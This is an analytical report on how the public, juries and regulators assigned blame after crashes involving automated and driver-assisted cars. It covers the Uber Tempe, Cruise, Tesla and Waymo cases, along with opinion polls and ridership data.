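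Moral Machine users couldn't show outcome bias, because they chose before any crash and knew what each option would lead to. Most blame experiments can't measure it either, because every version of the story ends in the same crash. The most direct evidence on cars so far comes from an experiment by Meder and colleagues. A collision made people judge swerving much more harshly but hardly affected their judgments of braking in lane.

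Experiments that vary the severity of a crash provide a weaker test, since all the outcomes are bad. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, severity did not change how much blame people attributed for each type of vehicle, though they blamed the government more after severe crashes. But Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hong, Wang and Lanz in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, particularly when the outcome was severe. It is therefore unclear whether a death hurts a machine's reputation more than that of a human who made the same mistake. These mixed results do suggest that a forecaster should ask about the government separately, since blame for regulators could lead to new rules even if the manufacturer's share stays the same.

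### When the law cannot hold the machine liable

People judging a vignette can assign part of the blame to the machine, but an American court can't, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. To find out who gets the machine's share of the blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Each person judged two of four cases and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

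About 36% of the mock jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One might expect the company to take over that share, as an employer does for an employee's negligence. One participant's answers in a case about a leaked manuscript show how it can go elsewhere:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
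| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The participant's actual second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In this example, removing the AI reduced the company's fault and more than doubled the victim's. In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, the company did not absorb all of it, and the victim or the user took on the rest. Much of this was proportional growth in everyone's share, but in 27% of the verdicts the victim or user gained more than that. The cases were not car crashes, and a passenger in a driverless taxi may get more sympathy than someone who typed a careless prompt. Even so, a survey that lets people blame the machine may overstate how much fault a jury would assign to the company behind it.

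In the last part of the study, the mock jurors learned how the law would convert their percentages into money. Under some rules, a small change that moved the percentages across a threshold could cost the victim all compensation or make the company liable for the user's share as well. Under those rules, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. The mock jurors mostly kept to their view of the facts even when the financial consequences were harsh.

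The study also tested the path model by asking the mock jurors whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the party with more of these factors against it got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% expected by chance. When two parties had the same factors against them, their shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. People's views of each party's duties and abilities therefore predict fairly well who will get more of the blame, but not how much each will get.

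## What was at issue in real car crashes

In the path model, people judge an unintended crash by who should and could have prevented it. Official investigations, recalls and court cases after several serious incidents show what investigators, prosecutors and jurors had to decide. Most of this evidence comes from officials, so it is more useful for understanding blame and rules than how the wider public felt.

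### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

The Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018 was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Early accounts had wrongly suggested that the car failed to notice her until shortly before the impact.

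| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
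| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car would steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too close to steer around |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB noted that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

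The car did not have to choose between victims. It was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit her, and at that speed it needed roughly 140 feet to stop under the braking limits Uber had set. The software did not recognise the emergency until the car was about 75 feet away.

Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late. Uber had also set Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.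 The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked.

The operator was supposed to make up for these limitations. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings don't settle legal liability, because the NTSB investigates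 causes and does not assign fault.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state about a week after the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

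The criminal case therefore ended with the person nearest to the machine taking the blame, a pattern Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The case fits that term only partly, because the operator had more control than it implies. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which the company should have guarded against.

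Uber's later changes are further evidence that the death was avoidable. The company made its software keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and it allowed Volvo's braking system to stay on. According to Uber, the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

The car's designers had failed to plan for someone crossing where this pedestrian did. She was crossing illegally, and the Moral Machine had measured how people weigh the lives of pedestrians who do so, but nobody had programmed the car to value her life less.

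### Cruise in San Francisco: the second movement

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a pedestrian walked into a crosswalk there against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her without braking and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

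In Cruise (2024), a filing to a California regulator, the company released two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent studied the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company had told officials.

Exponent found that the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. To miss her, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed. It started braking about half a second later and was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either.

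The car's next movement is harder to excuse. Just before the impact, the sensors that tracked objects for the collision system could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't classify this as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph until it detected a problem with the rotation of a wheel. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

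Neither movement involved a choice between victims. Before the collision, the car braked and steered slightly to the right to avoid an obstacle it had not identified. Afterwards, the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian.

The Nissan's driver fled. San Francisco police concluded that the driver was "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. But early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole collision and left out the Nissan, which the fire department's statement hadn't mentioned either. The first wave of hostile coverage, the largest Cruise had received for any incident, therefore rested partly on a mistake about who had caused the crash. In an experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, people with few facts also blamed a self-driving taxi slightly more than a human driver.

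Cruise's leaders then focused on correcting the mistake. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told that the car had dragged her. Cruise met federal and state regulators and the mayor's office that day, but nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play the full video and expected it to "speak for itself", but internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. At another meeting the video played without trouble, and the city transport, police and fire officials who saw it asked about the dragging.

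On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation. In its order, the department accused the company of failing to disclose a manoeuvre that had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it. It said it had learned of the manoeuvre from another agency. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information and making misleading public statements.

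Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. That finding is open to question. The firm worked for both Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators who complained. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

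The authorities also cared about the safety of the cars, not only about disclosure. Quinn Emanuel's report concentrates on communication because its assignment did not cover safety. The federal regulator NHTSA had opened an investigation eight days before the suspension. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of the defect that had made the car pull over. Cruise would have had to fix that defect even if it had described the dragging fully on the first day, and nobody can say whether full disclosure would have saved its permit.

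### A survey about conduct after a collision

Almost three years before the San Francisco crash, researchers surveyed Americans online about how driverless cars should behave after a collision. The survey ran from November 2020 to January 2021, and 1,138 people took part. The analysis covers the 612 who correctly answered a difficult question about what they had read.

The participants first considered an empty car approaching a place where the road narrows. If it stayed in its lane, there was a 0.2% chance that it would kill five road workers. If it changed lanes, there was a 1% chance that it would kill one. The expected number of deaths was the same:

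0.002 × 5 = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Some participants learned only this, and 61% of them wanted the car to change lanes. Others also learned that the car would register one of the two possible accidents but not the other. It would stop, call the police and record what had happened after an accident it registered, but drive on after one it didn't. The share who wanted it to change lanes was 48% when it would register only the accident with the five workers, and 72% when it would register only the accident with the single worker.

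The scenario specified that the victims would be dead either way, so registering the accident could not help them. People still preferred the car to take the risk that would let it behave properly afterwards. The 24-point difference came from a detail the Moral Machine leaves out, because its dilemmas end with the collision.

The researchers then asked directly what driverless cars should do after an accident. Between 91% and 94% of respondents said the cars should stop, call the police and record the accident, and between 81% and 91% thought the cars would do these things.

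In San Francisco, a driverless car broke the norm by driving on after hitting someone, and officials treated this as serious. The survey had therefore identified in advance a kind of conduct that would cause trouble, which none of the Moral Machine's nine factors did. The survey asked people to judge a relevant act rather than rank potential victims, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that attitudes predict behaviour better when both concern the same target and action.

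But anyone who had read the traffic code could have made the same prediction without a survey. Many countries already require human drivers to stop after an accident, and the survey's questions were based on an international convention with that rule.

The survey scenario also differs from the crash. In the survey, the bad car failed to detect the accident, and driving on made no difference to the victims. The Cruise car detected a collision but misidentified the point of impact, then dragged an injured woman along the road. People who condemned this may have cared mainly about the additional harm, which the survey deliberately excluded.

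The survey also had no question about how much a company should tell regulators. Its participants wanted the car to record the accident, and the Cruise car recorded its accident in nine camera views. The company then failed to explain what the recording showed. Wanting a record suggests that people want to be able to find out what happened, but that barely counts as predicting the dispute over disclosure.

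The survey correctly predicted one of the rules people would apply to a driverless car after a crash, but it did not predict how strongly they would react or what role the company's silence would play.

### Tesla in Florida: dividing the fault

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the SUV and seriously injured her boyfriend.

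The case went to trial in a federal court in Miami as *Benavides v. Tesla*. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it on roads it couldn't handle, while exaggerating its abilities. They also accused Tesla of withholding data from the crash. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator and who admitted that he hadn't been paying attention. Nobody argued that Autopilot had chosen to hit these two people instead of someone else.

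In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal.

This verdict is a rare chance to compare a real jury with predictions from invented crashes. Awad, Levine and their co-authors had expected juries to clear manufacturers when the human and the machine both made mistakes. Like their participants, this jury put more blame on the human, but it still held Tesla partly liable. A company with the smaller share of the fault can still owe a very large sum, because punitive damages depend on how badly the jury thinks it behaved. One verdict can't show how juries generally decide, particularly as Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

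Outsiders may learn little about what the software did in a fatal crash, as two later cases show. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes crashes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. In both, a Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a freeway traffic lane at night. Other vehicles hit the stopped cars, and both Tesla drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to the federal regulator, but Tesla had blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information.

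The cars might have stopped because they malfunctioned or because the drivers had become unresponsive. Until someone finds out why they stopped, these crashes provide little evidence about who was to blame. As far as anyone outside Tesla can tell, neither crash involved a choice between potential victims.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule.

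NHTSA opened the first federal investigation on October 17, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It was prompted by a single incident in which a Waymo car failed to remain stopped near a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The investigation concerned traffic violations, so NHTSA acted without waiting for a car to hit a child.

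Waymo announced a software recall in December to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule meant to keep traffic moving contributed to the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

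The recall did not end the violations. The NTSB opened its own investigation into incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. One of those buses was on a route for children with special needs. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) described an Austin incident in which a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received assistance from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still extended. In dilemma surveys, the car makes every decision, but in this case the operator may have been partly responsible.

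In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported six more in Atlanta, and Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The lack of citations is somewhat reassuring, but a car can break the law without getting one, and few school buses run during the summer holidays.

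These cases involved no dilemma, because the cars could have waited behind the buses with only a short delay. Waymo was also the obvious party to blame, because it designed the software, owned the cars and had assured the regulator that the problem was fixed.

### The child in Santa Monica

The January 23, 2026 collision near a Santa Monica school is more relevant to Awad's forecast, because a driverless car did hit a child. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked hard from about 17 mph and was going less than 6 mph when it hit the child. The child had minor injuries.

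If those speeds are correct, braking removed almost 90% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact, since kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. But the speeds come from the company under investigation. They also don't show whether the car should have been going slower than 17 mph before the child appeared, given the children, parked cars and crossing guard on the street.

The collision doesn't test the 2018 paper's prediction of a backlash, because the car was not protecting anyone else at the child's expense. It fits better with Awad's more cautious remark in the press that a car's failure to give a child special treatment might cause some reaction. The federal investigations of the school buses and of the Santa Monica collision both concerned the special care drivers owe children. This arguably gives some support to the idea that people expect driverless cars to treat children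 differently.

The support is weak, though. School-bus laws and reduced speed limits near schools existed long before the Moral Machine, so anyone could have expected regulators to enforce them. The survey also measured the wrong kind of special treatment. Respondents judged whether a car should kill an old person to save a child, whereas the investigators wanted to know whether the car should have slowed down or stayed where it was. Many people who oppose killing the old person to save the child would still want cars to drive slowly past a school.

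The Santa Monica case fits better with the hindsight experiment by Meder and colleagues, in which a collision hardly changed people's view of braking in lane. The Waymo car braked, and the investigation was not about a failure to swerve. But this is only one collision with minor injuries, and people might have judged the same manoeuvre more harshly if a child had died.

In both this case and Cruise's, a person suddenly appeared in front of a driverless car. Waymo told NHTSA about its collision on the day it happened, while Cruise left out the worst part of its own and lost its permit. Because the Cruise car also dragged a badly injured woman, comparing the cases can't show how much of the difference in treatment was due to openness. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) linked the Santa Monica collision to the school-bus investigation and to the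 public's lack of trust, which suggests that a company's earlier conduct can affect how people see a later crash.

### Looking for a real choice between victims

None of the official accounts of these cases describes software that weighed one person against another. Uber's records are especially useful here because they also cover minor incidents. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves:

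- In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind.
- In two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car.
- In one, the Uber car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane.
- In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

The last of these comes closest to a dilemma, but a human made the decision and the car that the operator hit was parked.

A driverless car may still have faced a choice between victims. Companies hold most of the evidence and often keep it secret. Tesla blacked out its descriptions of the two freeway deaths, and Cruise published Exponent's analysis with long passages about the software removed. Even a complete record might not settle the question, because software that compares the overall risk of several possible paths may move danger from one person to another without representing this as a choice between them.

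The cases do involve trade-offs that engineers made in advance. Uber's one-second delay reduced unnecessary emergency braking, which can endanger passengers and people in vehicles behind, but it increased the danger to anyone in front of the car. Cruise's instruction to pull over after some collisions kept cars from blocking traffic, but it could make a car drive on with someone trapped underneath. Waymo's features for priority vehicles may have involved a similar trade-off.

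An engineer can't use the Moral Machine's dilemmas to decide how long a delay like Uber's should be. A more useful survey might ask how many unnecessary emergency stops passengers would accept to prevent one pedestrian's death. The answers could help with the design and might also indicate what people would find unforgivable if a company got it wrong.

These cases don't refute the forecast of a backlash over sacrificed children, because none of the cars did what the forecast describes. But in every case where the complaint is clear, people objected to something that didn't involve a dilemma.

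| Case | Choice between victims | Main complaint | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Absent | The software didn't recognise a pedestrian and the operator wasn't watching | The operator in criminal court; the NTSB also criticised Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Absent | The car dragged an injured woman and the company didn't tell regulators clearly | The Nissan's driver for the first collision, according to police; Cruise for its car and its silence, according to regulators |
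| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 (verdict in 2025) | Absent | The driver looked away and Tesla let him use Autopilot on an unsuitable road | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%) |
| Tesla, Florida and Arizona freeways, 2025 | None known | The cars stopped in moving lanes and Tesla withheld the details | Unclear |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–2026 | Absent | The cars passed stopped school buses, even after a recall | Waymo |
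| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Absent | The car may not have been cautious enough near a school | Unclear; NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo |

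## How attitudes and use changed after crashes

The main evidence of how people other than investigators, prosecutors and jurors reacted to these crashes comes from opinion polls and counts of paid rides. In 2026 most Americans still told pollsters they would not want to ride in a driverless car, but Waymo gave more rides in California in September than in any previous month.

### Fear before and after three crashes

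The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride | Well-known crash since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 78% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | First death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot, May 2016 |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber in Tempe, March 2018 |
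| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

The rise in fear in 2018 is the clearest sign of a public reaction. Fear had been easing, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), but it rose in the four months that included the death in Tempe. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) gives no sample size. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports about 1,000 respondents for the 2025 poll. If the polls used to measure the 2018 rise were each about that size, the true rise was probably between 6 and 14 percentage points.

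Millennials' fear rose from 49% to 64%, and AAA singled them out as the generation most affected. But they may have reacted no more strongly than other generations, because the margin of error on their change is almost nine points if they made up a quarter of each sample.

The increase lasted for at least most of a year. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reported that 71% were still afraid in early 2019, and AAA still attributed this to high-profile crashes. By early 2022 the figure was down to 55%, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, but comparing the older polls with the newer ones is risky. Only 7% of drivers were unsure how they felt in 2018, compared with about a quarter in 2023, which suggests that AAA may have changed the question or the possible answers. The share who trusted self-driving vehicles was 20% in 2018 and 9% in 2023, so attitudes would seem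 to have got much worse between those years judging by trust, but slightly better judging by fear.

The series shows no visible effect from the other two crashes. Kahl notes that every major American news organisation covered the 2016 Tesla death, while none of the more than 40,000 other road deaths that year got comparable attention. Yet Fortune (2017) reported that the share of people afraid to ride was the same in early 2017 as the year before. In early 2024, a few months after Cruise's crash and the loss of its permit, the share was 66%. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) described this as a failure to recover from the previous year's spike, but that spike came before the Cruise crash.

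Fear also changed when there was no crash to explain it. It fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, both larger changes than the ten-point rise after Tempe. The Tempe death probably did frighten people, since the timing fits and the coverage was intense, but fear varies so much anyway that the death may not have caused the whole rise.

### Telling a crash apart from other news

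AAA interviewed different people in each poll, months apart, so other events between the polls could also have affected the results. Five days after the Tempe crash, for example, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California. AAA's figures don't show which death worried people more.

Several other designs would work better. If a poll is under way when a crash occurs, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after. Daily polling can date a change to within a few days. A panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly, rules out the possibility that the second sample contained more nervous people. But panel members also hear other news, so researchers need a comparison group that the crash affected less.

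Suppose fear rises by ten points in the city where a crash happened and by six in a similar city elsewhere. The best estimate of the crash's local effect is the four-point difference. This method assumes that fear would otherwise have changed equally in both cities. It also leaves out any effect the crash had on the whole country, which could matter for the Tempe death because it was national news.

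The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analysed yearly surveys of licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. Comfort with fully automated subways and trains increased, while comfort with driverless taxis and privately owned driverless cars declined, so drivers were not turning against automation in general. They also came to trust driver assistance more and to prefer it over other levels of automation, even though people had died in Teslas while using it. Because the surveys were taken every July and August, they can't link any of these trends to a particular crash.

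Social media posts only partly solve the timing problem. Researchers can collect them from the day before a crash and the day after, but the people who post afterward may not be the ones who posted before, and a crash brings in people who are already angry. A larger share of posts can therefore be negative even if no one has changed their mind. Posts are more useful for learning what people object to, such as the publicity that commenters blamed in the analysis Yamazoe and Yamaguchi mentioned.

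Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February 20 and May 10, 2026, starting four weeks after a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, which is in the county. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Without a similar figure from before January, there is no way to know whether the collision contributed to the low rating. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it.

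People can be uneasy about driverless cars without a crash nearby. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy, although none of the crashes in AAA's series happened in Britain.

### Paid rides

Ride counts measure what people do, and California's are fairly reliable because they come from reports that companies must file with the state's Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires even companies in the pilot programme to submit detailed data once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

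After the Cruise crash, the company's ridership fell to zero because the state suspended its permit, not because customers stayed away. Waymo, the other company with driverless taxis in San Francisco, offers better evidence of whether people avoided the technology. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that use stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024, then rose to nearly five million by September 2025. Nationally, Waymo gave fewer than one million rides in 2023 and four million in 2024, according to Contrary Research. If the Cruise crash put people off Waymo, the effect was too small or too brief to stop this growth, though it could have delayed it by some months.

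A second case is Waymo after the school-bus investigations and the Santa Monica collision. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the regulator's data to track the company's rides through the following summer.

| Period | Waymo rides per week in California | Events since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 238,000 | |
| April 2026 | 330,400 | School-bus investigation and recall; collision with the child |
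| June 2026 | About 315,000 | Waymo stopped using freeways |
| July and August 2026 | About 288,000 | Freeway service resumed at the end of July |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 | Access to freeways gradually returned |

The first figure follows from Hubbard's finding that rides grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. Weekly rides increased by about 39% between September and April, when the news about children was most alarming. The summer dip coincided with Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, which made many trips slower or impossible. Riders seem to have responded more to how useful the service was to them than to its record with school buses.

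The incidents may still have reduced the number of rides Waymo gave. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed about 14 million Waymo trips from the first thousand days of California's commercial service, and Streetsblog SF (2026) reported from the same study that the industry had grown by an average of 15% a month. At that rate, it would double every five months, whereas growth of 50% a year is only about 3.4% a month. Hubbard's newsletter had already reported a slowdown in the first quarter of 2026. Bad publicity may have contributed to it, but growth tends to slow anyway once a service has reached its keenest customers. To measure the loss, researchers would have to know how many rides Waymo would have given without the incidents.

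Ridership also depends on how many cars a company has and where it may operate. A company can gain riders after a crash by opening in a new city, even if some of its old customers have left. Counts of customers who stopped riding would show those departures, but the state publishes only totals.

### Riders choose, pedestrians do not

Driverless car ridership can reach record highs even if people mean what they tell pollsters. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 American adults, 55% said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in a driverless car. Another 32% said they would, and 4% already had. If everyone in that 32% took a ride, the number of people who had tried one would grow ninefold without anyone in the 55% changing their mind.

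Other polls also found that few people had ridden in a driverless car and that many were reluctant to. Bishop's (2026) *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* also reported that 71% of 5,119 adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 adults, found that 7% had ridden in one. In 2025, AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* found that 53% would not choose a driverless taxi, very close to YouGov's figure.

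If anything, people who say they would ride in a driverless taxi overstate how soon they will. In YouGov's survey, 19% of respondents believed that driverless taxis operated in their city or town, but only 3% had taken one there, or about one in six of those who thought they could. By comparison, 36% of all respondents had ridden in one somewhere or said they would like to. The comparison is rough, since people in cities with driverless taxis may differ from everyone else, and many may not have needed a taxi yet. Still, the gap is in the same direction as in most studies of hypothetical payment, where people overstate what they would pay.

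Riders also differ from the rest of the public. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and older. YipitData (2026) tracked electronic receipts from 268 people who later adopted Waymo and 9,493 Uber customers in the same markets who never did. In the first half of 2025, the future adopters averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips and the others averaged 12.9. A small group of frequent riders can account for many trips, so the number of rides can rise without more people being willing to ride.

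Bishop found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. Even among those who had ridden, most would be less than very comfortable. A first ride may make people more comfortable, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to take one, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

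Ride counts measure only passengers' choices, but pedestrians and cyclists share the road with self-driving cars whether they want to or not. The people hit in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were both pedestrians. YouGov found that 62% of Americans would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars and 27% would feel safe, compared with 65% who would feel safe in a city without them. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22% were comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, although about a quarter said they would be more willing to cross in front of one than in front of a human driver because they trusted it to stop.

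People who dislike sharing the road with driverless cars can't opt out the way a customer can, so they are more likely to turn to officials. In YouGov's survey, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis where they lived, and 71% wanted more regulation. Some people who want regulation still support the cars. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that people in Texas, where the Austin school district violations had occurred, supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

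Public opinion of a company and interest in using it can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported in October 2026 that the public's impression of Waymo declined while consideration, the share of people who would think of using it, rose faster. This could happen if more people wanted a ride while others became more hostile.

### How safe is safe enough

In 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey on how safe self-driving vehicles would have to be for people to accept them. The 499 respondents said whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving vehicles and others the risk from human drivers. By comparing how often people accepted each level, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents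 wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

If self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers replaced all of them in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, 8,000 to 10,000 people would still die each year, or 22 to 27 a day. Even the stricter standard would allow 400 deaths a year. After the single death in Tempe, fear rose by about ten points. People who accept a rate of deaths in a questionnaire therefore seem unlikely to stay calm when they read about each one.

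Still, the reaction to Tempe may have been reasonable. By March 2018, self-driving test cars had driven far fewer miles than American drivers cover per road death. One death in so few miles was a reason to suspect that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, so even a person who only wanted them to be as safe as human drivers could consistently have become more afraid.

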